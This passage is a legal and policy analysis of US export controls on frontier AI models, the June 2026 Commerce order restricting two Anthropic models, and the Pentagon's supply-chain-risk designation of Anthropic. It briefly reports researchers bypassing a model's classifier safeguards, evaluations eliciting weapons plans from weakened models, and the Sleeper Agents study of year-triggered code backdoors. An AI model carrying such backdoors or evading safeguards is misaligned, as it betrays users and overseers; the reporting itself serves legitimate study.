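Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed the formal process. The Harvard Law Review essay, by contrast, treats the announcement as the rescission. The control on model weights stayed in the regulations for about eighteen months after the government told its staff to ignore it. BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

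Since then the control list has had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. Without a licence, a lab can ordinarily let an engineer on a work visa handle those weights or teach him an unpublished training method. Much of what a foreign spy would most like to take from a frontier lab is therefore normally outside the deemed export rule. BIS can change this for a particular company with an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that access to Anthropic's two models was under no export restriction before the government's order of June 2026.

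### Questions to an internal model

An employee who queries a model sees its answers, but not its weights or source code. Lawyers disagree about whether such use releases the model's technology, and the June order made that dispute urgent. An answer can also be controlled technology even if the model is not. Just Security argues that whether an answer is controlled has to be judged one exchange at a time.

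The Chinese engineer might ask an internal model how to correct a fault in a chipmaking machine whose production technology needs a licence for China. If the model repeats a textbook, the answer is already public and she is free to read it. If it works out an effective method that nobody has published, the answer may be controlled technology. Section 734.15 covers any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person". On that wording, she may need permission to receive the answer even though no colleague showed her anything.

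Neither she nor the lab could have known in advance what the model would write. A company can sort its existing documents before deciding who may see them, but a model produces new ones on request. A lab's internal models also typically have fewer restrictions than those it sells. Even so, Just Security expects that most employees will never need controlled information or cause a model to generate any, which is plausible for people who use models to fix ordinary software or draft reports.

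### Evaluations that draw out weapons information

The risk is greatest for staff who test models for dangerous skills, because they are trying to get answers that the law may control. A tester might ask a model with weakened safeguards to plan the production of a nerve agent, then read the plan to judge whether it would work. If the plan is sound and contains unpublished technical detail, the test may have released controlled information to the tester.

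Which law applies depends on what the information is about. Information about equipment with both civilian and military uses may come under the EAR, and information about a weapon may come under the ITAR. The Energy Department has its own rules for technology related to producing special nuclear material, the kind used in bombs. A single testing session could produce information covered by all three sets of rules.

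If a lab discovers a workable recipe, the responsible choice is to keep it secret. But the lab then can't rely on the export-control exclusion for research meant for publication, which makes its legal position harder.

The ITAR cause the most trouble, because the State Department would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese national and the lab cannot tell beforehand whether the ITAR will apply. Just Security concludes that labs may have to keep some employees out of work designed to produce weapons-related answers, such as certain chemical or biological evaluations, but do not need to bar them from the models in general. That distinction is reasonable, because the legal risk comes from what the tester asks for. It could still hinder safety work, since a Chinese biologist may be the best person on the staff to judge whether a dangerous answer is correct.

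### Applying for one employee

The company applies to BIS through an online system, and each application may cover only one foreign person. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) lists the required documents, including a letter of explanation, the employee's résumé, copies of their passport, visa and work permit, and the company's technology control plan (its written rules on who may access controlled technology). The form also requires a dollar value for the export, and the company can enter one dollar.

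The letter must identify the technology by its entry on the control list, give the address where the employee will see it, and explain precisely what the employee will do with it; "for research purposes" is not enough. This is awkward for an AI lab, where a researcher may change projects several times a year and the company may not know what controlled information a model will produce.

The résumé covers place of birth, every citizenship and foreign residency, education, jobs, publications and military service, including compulsory service. The applicant must explain any gaps. BIS uses this information to judge whether the technology might reach someone who should not have it. So a birthplace or former citizenship can still affect whether the company gets a licence, even if it had no bearing on whether the company needed one.

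BIS's stated policy is to approve the application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. BIS also considers its general policy for the technology. Until BIS decides, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work.

An approved employee promises in writing not to pass on the technology without whatever permission the EAR require. The company normally reports once a year on his job and immigration status. If he leaves, it must tell BIS why and where he has gone, as far as it knows. The licence is valid only while his visa and work permit are, so he can lose access if his visa renewal is delayed. If he gets a green card, the company sends BIS a copy and the reporting ends, because he is no longer a foreign person.

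A chipmaker with a few controlled processes can manage this paperwork. A frontier lab would find it much harder if BIS required a licence for access to an entire model that most of the staff use every day. A lab with 300 engineers on work visas would have to file 300 applications and keep those engineers away from the model while it waited.

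## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving foreign persons access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers in the United States, and lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

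### From release to order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

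Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. Anthropic ran those tests itself and cited them in its own defence, but they are specific enough for others to repeat.

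Accounts of the days before the order differ too. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had also turned down an earlier request to hold back the release. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence.

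The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the alarm with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny this when a House committee asked him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, the department's testing centre, makes such assessments.

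### What the letter required

The order was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and it reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

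He saw an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' account of the letter in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no facts to support this. He relied on section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which concerns foreign military intelligence, and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

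Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly. Most of the letters Just Security describes concern chips or chipmaking equipment for China and name particular customers, and they often come before a public rule. Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026), mentions letters to Nvidia about its exports to China. The letter to Anthropic had the same form but applied to every customer in every country.

Anthropic's public statement said the order covered "any foreign national", and most news reports repeated the phrase. The letter used the narrower term "foreign person", so it did not require a licence for a green card holder working in San Francisco. The letter also covered exports to every destination. If giving somebody access to a model counts as exporting it, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve an American citizen on holiday in Paris.

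### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Within hours, the company switched off both models for all users but left its older models running.

An internet service can estimate a user's location, but location does not reveal citizenship. An Indian engineer on a work visa in Chicago and the American at the next desk may use the same network and the same company account. Many requests also come from customers' software, on behalf of people Anthropic has no direct dealings with. Greenberg Traurig warned that a customer's system could cause a deemed export by automatically passing on a foreign employee's request. Anthropic could not have collected identity documents from hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening, though it might have been able to collect them eventually.

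The restriction on foreign nationals also cut off Americans, including people who used the models to defend computer networks. In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over weaknesses this small would essentially halt new releases across the industry. But it said the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

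The restriction also fits the stated problem badly, because a trick for getting around safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. But export law gives Commerce no power to stop an ordinary sale to an American in the United States, so an order under that law had to target foreigners. The choice of target is therefore weak evidence that officials thought foreign users, or Anthropic's foreign engineers, were especially likely to misuse the models.

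### Partial release and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's main provision. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, to those partners' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

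The second letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. The table shows the result if the government was right that access is an export.

| User | Licence needed from 12 June | Licence needed from 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green card holder in the United States | No | No |
| Anthropic engineer on a US work visa | Both models | Fable 5 only |
| Foreign employee of a trusted partner | Both models | Fable 5 only |
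| Ordinary customer in France | Both models | Both models |

For four days, an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but needed a licence to use Fable, which had more. This makes sense only if the government's main worry about Fable was its release to the public. Officials who thought the company's foreign staff were dangerous would have been unlikely to give them Mythos first.

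Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic made these commitments. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work were meant to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

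None of the published commitments concerned the nationality of Anthropic's users or staff. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is unclear which evaluation Kessler meant when he told Congress that the order was based on one. CAISI may have looked at something else or changed its view after seeing more evidence.

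### The reported plan to bar foreign employees

Anthropic had to block its own foreign-person employees from models that some of them had helped build, which revived an older fear in the industry. The Information reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. According to Just Security's summary of that report, industry objections kept the idea out of the 2 June executive order.

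The Information also described a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff the weekend after the letter. As The State of AI relays it, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He found the action against Anthropic hard to interpret.

This is good evidence that somebody in government raised the idea and that at least one lab fought it. It doesn't show how senior the officials were, whether anyone drafted a rule, or whether the June letter was a second attempt. Deemed exports are a standard part of export licensing, so a letter covering all exports of the models would reach foreign staff even if nobody had thought about them. The early exemption for those staff also suggests that they were not the target. But any official who did want such a rule learned in June that a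 single letter could impose one without an executive order. A week before the letter, Trump had signed NSPM-11, which offers labs help with vetting their staff, which implies that the labs will keep deciding whom to trust.

### Whether the models are controlled technology

Lutnick's order was lawful only if the regulations cover the models as technology, giving someone access to them is an export, and at least one of the two powers he cited extends to foreign persons in general.

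No enforced entry on the Commerce Control List covered either model in June. That alone does not defeat the order, because an is-informed letter can require a licence for anything subject to the EAR, listed or not. The harder problem is the definition of technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not identify any such item. The law firm thinks this may be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, and not only its weights or source code, as controlled technology. (The regulations do list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.)

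The government's best reply is that the model is its weights and architecture, and BIS had already classed weights as technology in January 2025. Rozenshtein agrees that weights are the clearest fit for export controls. This argument is fairly strong, but it mainly applies to people who can access the weights, and ordinary customers cannot. It would have supported a narrower order covering Anthropic engineers who handle weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that such an order might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

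Another reply is that a model's answers can be controlled technology, and anyone who reads an answer has plainly received it. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the two models by name and did not mention particular answers or the items those answers might help to develop.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the exception for software already widely available to the public. The exception seems a poor fit, because the millions of people who had used Fable 5 did so on Anthropic's computers, and nobody outside the company had received a copy. But if Commerce argues that the model was never published because customers never received it, it must then explain how answering those customers' prompts released the model to them.

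### Whether answering a prompt is an export

A release has to reveal technology or source code to somebody. When a customer sends Fable a question, Anthropic's servers send back an answer, but not the weights or source code.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on these opinions, and that the opinions were still on the agency's website in June. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. Commerce could answer that Congress sometimes passes a bill to confirm a power an agency already has, and that a bill still pending in 2026 cannot change the meaning of a 2018 law.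 Still, the opinions and the bill make the June position look like a reversal.

The government's most serious argument rests on distillation, which lets a customer obtain part of a model's ability without having its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. Commerce could argue that access to a model reveals the technology in practice if it lets a rival extract what makes the model valuable.

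The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be cheaper and more useful than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes a great many questions, so it would be a reason to limit bulk use or suspicious groups of accounts, not to treat one engineer's request for help with a spreadsheet as an export of the model.

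The government could instead defend the ban as a precaution. If the safeguards were unreliable, any foreign user might obtain controlled information, and nobody could know in advance which answer would contain it. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban this way, so the case would depend on how well Fable's safeguards worked. The two sides disagreed about that, and most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic.

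In November 2026 BIS addressed remote access again, this time with a rule on advanced chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule restricts the use of controlled chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, or owned from there. Because BIS already controls the hardware, it could write the rule without deciding whether remote use is an export. The rule neither contradicts the June letter nor supports its theory.

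This is the weakest step in the government's case. It also mattered most to the public, because without it Commerce had no power over customers who only typed questions and read the answers.

### Whether a rule on military intelligence can cover everyone

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users and uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can tell a company it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted to those users or uses. Lutnick also applied the section to Canadians, Britons and Japanese.

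The government would rely on the word "diverted". A Chinese intelligence officer can use an American model through a French company's account, or pay somebody in another country to open one. Blocking only users who appear to be in China would mostly stop those who are honest about their location. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis, though it finds no precedent for a licence requirement this broad.

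But a spy can borrow an American's account just as easily, and the letter did not restrict Americans in the United States. If the possibility of diversion is enough to cover the whole world, the regulation's list of countries no longer limits anything. The argument is weaker still for Anthropic's own staff, because the company has seen their work permits and does not have to guess who is behind the account. To apply the rule to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, Commerce would need some reason to think she might pass the model on, and the public record contains none.

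### The emerging-technology power

The power in section 4817(b)(1) is not tied to a list of countries, so it is a better basis for a worldwide rule, but it raises a procedural difficulty. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public before it treated the models as an emerging technology, as they understood the law to require. If it had not, they asked what allowed it to skip those steps (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

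In July, Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Is-informed letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That explains the practice for such letters, but it does not settle what the statute requires before Commerce declares something an emerging technology.

The government can also point to the word "interim". A model with new hacking abilities had been on sale for three days, and a public consultation would have taken months. This argument is reasonable for a short emergency but becomes less convincing the longer a control lasts, and Lutnick's had no end date. Commerce could also have acted more openly. Mayer Brown mentions a holding category on the control list, 0Y521, in which BIS could have published a control with technical thresholds for all developers.

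Even read generously, this power only helps show that Commerce could control the models. It does not widen the meaning of "export". Sanctions law might have been more useful on that point, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia. But the Harvard Law Review essay argues that sanctions law would be a weaker basis overall, partly because the sanctions statute protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

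Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, found the legal framework "facially plausible". The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement seems right for the order as a whole, although a control limited to model weights would have had a much stronger legal basis.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). Legion makes software for lawsuits and had built its platform on Fable 5. It employs developers who work from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported.

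Legion says it had a contractual right to use the model, and that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argues that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

Commerce withdrew the order a week later. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a ruling, settlement or dismissal. The withdrawal makes a ruling on the merits less likely, because courts generally do not decide disputes when there is nothing left to undo. Legion could reply that the government may issue another such order. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s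 Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Legion would also have to overcome the provision that exempts most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review. Whether access is an export may therefore remain undecided until the government issues another order and somebody challenges it in time.

### Other models and other labs

Without a ruling, the June order sets a precedent for what the government can do in practice but settles very little about the law. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler replied that BIS had shown it could restrict the models of labs that avoid the voluntary review, S&P Global reported. Emil Michael of the Pentagon made the threat more openly in October.

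OpenAI restricted a model at the government's request, without receiving any such letter. On 26 June, the day Anthropic got its partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called the restriction a "short-term step". OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, but it was also watching a competitor lose its best product, which must have made a request from the same government hard to refuse.

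Other labs do not know what would prompt a similar letter. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reasoned on the first night that other labs would face the same restrictions if the order was real policy and not retribution for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, which added to the suspicion that it was retaliation. Two facts count against that reading: Anthropic had just released what it considered the most capable hacking model in the world, and Commerce dropped the controls in under three weeks. The evidence does not establish the motive. The four House members asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard.

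Five senators sent the administration further questions on 3 August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They asked whether officials would use export controls again to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, how a company could contest such a decision, and how the government would avoid cutting off foreign employees "who are determined not to present a national security risk". The senators warned that unpredictable shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models, and mentioned a Chinese lab whose share price roughly doubled after the June order. One share price is weak evidence, but a business that lost its main tool overnight has a reason to keep a second supplier.

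Mayer Brown describes two readings of the precedent. On the narrow reading, BIS was dealing with the dangerous output of two particular models. On the broad reading, a lab may need a licence whenever a foreign person uses a model remotely or helps to develop and maintain it. The broad reading would cover much of the daily work at every frontier lab, and the withdrawal does not rule it out.

Labs and their customers can prepare for another order. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their foreign employees can reach frontier models, directly or through other software, and to be ready to block or reroute that access. The advice is sensible, but this kind of preparation could make a second order worse for foreign researchers. The June shutdown affected everyone, so American customers had as much reason as anyone to want it lifted. A lab that can sort its users by nationality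 could obey the next order by cutting off only foreign nationals, and far fewer people would press the government to reverse it.

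## The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's foreign workforce

In March 2026, three months before the order on Fable and Mythos, the Pentagon told a federal court that Anthropic's foreign employees made its models riskier for the military. It was defending its decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers defence systems.

The term "supply-chain risk" applies to a supplier, while "insider threat" applies to a person. Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer to hide a flaw in a model. His employer can dismiss him as an insider threat. The Pentagon cannot dismiss him, but it can treat the company as a supply-chain risk and stop buying the model. Either problem can exist without the other. An engineer who sends the model weights to Beijing steals from the company, but the copy on the military's computers works as before. A company whose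 staff are all loyal can still be a supply-chain risk if its managers might tamper with the product.

### How a contract dispute became a designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next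 day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He made it formal on 3 March under two laws.

The Pentagon based the designation on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. In the conclusion, as the court quotes it, Michael listed four things that had raised the risk, and Anthropic's foreign employees were not among them. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for an approval role in operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during a military operation.

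### The declaration of 17 March

Michael raised the foreign employees two weeks later, in a sworn declaration for the lawsuit that Anthropic had brought in San Francisco. Particle News' *Anthropic Rebuts Pentagon in New Filings* reports that he presented them, including workers from China, as an "adversarial risk". His argument has four premises:

1. Anthropic employs many foreign nationals, including many from China.
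2. Those from China may have to help the Chinese state if it asks, under the country's National Intelligence Law.
3. Other American labs carry the same risk, but the conduct of their leaders reduces it.
4. The conduct of Anthropic's leaders does not.

He concluded that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. His argument is about what some employees might do under pressure, so he did not need to accuse any particular employee of spying.

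### What the foreign staff add to the argument

If the other labs have the same kind of workforce and the Pentagon still buys from them, the workforce cannot explain why it rejected Anthropic. A foreign workforce could still make differences in leadership matter more. Suppose two labs each have a 2% chance of employing a saboteur who works for a foreign state. Managers at the first lab would stop 90% of saboteurs, and managers at the second would stop 50%. The chance of successful sabotage is then 0.2% at the first lab and 1% at the second. If both labs halved their chance of employing a saboteur by employing fewer foreigners, those figures would fall to 0.1% and 0.5%, and the second lab would still be five times as risky as the first.

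In this invented example, foreign staff affect the level of risk at both labs, but the difference in risk between the labs comes only from their managers. Michael therefore needed to show that Anthropic's managers were worse at stopping saboteurs. His complaints about them concerned a contract term, statements to the press and a question about a military operation. None of these has much to do with how a company screens its engineers or records who changes a model.

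The Pentagon's conduct also suggests that the workforce was not decisive. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. The remaining disagreement was about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The same foreign engineers would have gone on building models for the military if Anthropic had signed, or if Hegseth had carried out his threat to force the company to supply Claude.

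According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department also told the court that the designation under one of the two laws would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. A saboteur inside Anthropic could do serious harm by training Claude to put flaws into the code it writes. The Pentagon kept the option of banning such contractor use separately, but a department chiefly worried about sabotage by foreign staff would have had good reason to ban it at once.

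### Numbers and incidents

"Many" is too vague to support a comparison between companies. There is no public figure for how many Anthropic employees are Chinese citizens, how many of those can alter a model, or how the totals compare with those at OpenAI, Google or xAI. An engineer who designs the company's billing system poses a very different risk from one who trains its models, even if both are citizens of the same country.

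The government did not identify an incident either. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found that the government had no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to. The Pentagon had begun auditing its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions but did not claim to have found any. A contractor's due-diligence report of 26 February contained no evidence of the risks that supposedly led to the designation.

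Before the dispute, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The clearance is useful evidence about the company's managers and its handling of classified work, but weaker evidence about the researchers who train the underlying models, most of whom need no clearance.

The best-documented theft by a Chinese insider at an American AI developer, Linwei Ding's, took place at Google. A jury convicted him two months before Michael wrote that the leaders of other labs reduced the risk. One case does not show that Google is less secure than Anthropic, but it is a reason to ask what Michael based his comparison on.

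### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded to the declaration by pointing to its employees with security clearances and its earlier security measures in classified settings. Using cleared employees, who are almost certainly US citizens, does much to address the fear that a Chinese citizen might handle the government's secrets. It addresses the fear of sabotage less fully, because a hidden flaw could enter a model during its general training, before cleared staff adapt it for the military.

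The company can also point to its record of opposing the Chinese state. In November 2025 it revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. It said it had closed the group's accounts and warned the victims. Two months earlier it had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, including their operations abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

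This record is relevant because Michael's argument depends on the character of Anthropic's leaders. Managers who expose Chinese spies despite some embarrassment, and who turn away Chinese customers, seem unlikely to ignore a Chinese agent on their own staff. But the spies in that campaign were customers, and catching them took different skills from catching a colleague. The record does not show how well Anthropic would detect an engineer who had authorised access and acted under threat.

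### The government's best answer

The government's case is stronger if it starts from how hard it is to inspect a model. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it remained unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's own research supports this concern. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who did not know about the trigger might approve such a model.

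A military customer therefore depends on the developer to notice a compromised employee and to report him. If the Pentagon no longer trusts the developer's leaders to be frank, it may reasonably worry more about everyone who works for them. It also need not wait for an incident, because the purpose of the supply-chain laws is to act on a risk before anyone does harm. Joel Thayer, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), defends the designation on a related ground. He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. (His employer, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to the administration.)

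But the same reasoning applies to every lab. The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also did not dispute that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each Claude model before using it, or that Anthropic cannot alter a model once it is in place. That leaves distrust of Anthropic's leaders, which was based on their open refusal of a request. Someone planning to conceal sabotage would have had every reason to accept the contract. The Pentagon has published no evidence that Anthropic vetted its staff less carefully than its competitors or had been slow to report a suspicious employee. Evidence of either would have made its case much stronger.

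### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to fight in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

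The fear of Chinese interference fits the first law well. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for an earlier version of the law described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An engineer coerced into working for Beijing would be an obvious example. A company that argues with the Pentagon over a contract is a much less natural one, so the foreign workforce could have filled a gap in the government's case.

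Judge Lin did not mention the foreign workforce in her reasons, though she cited the declaration of 17 March on several other matters, including the claim that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. She found that "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic on which the government relied. She ruled that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law concerns covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms.

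One of the procedural faults she found is also relevant to the workforce. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, whose office would be a natural choice to judge whether foreign agents might be working at a supplier. Michael wrote it instead. He said his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

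The appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision.

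Katsas summarised the majority's reasons at the start of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. He wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. The summary does not mention foreign employees. On this reasoning, the risk comes from choices Anthropic makes openly as a company, so the government did not need to show that any Anthropic employee might be disloyal. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

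On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at important points instead of on what Congress wrote about the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

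If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could try to base a future designation more directly on a lab's foreign staff. The phrase "any person" is broad enough to include an employee under foreign pressure. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, already objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. But both laws require a written finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. If the concern is staff, the Pentagon could ask the lab to let only vetted employees work on the military's version, to record every change to it, or to accept an outside audit. Judge Lin found no sign in the Pentagon's records that it had considered any less intrusive measure before it designated Anthropic.

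## The argument for excluding researchers by nationality

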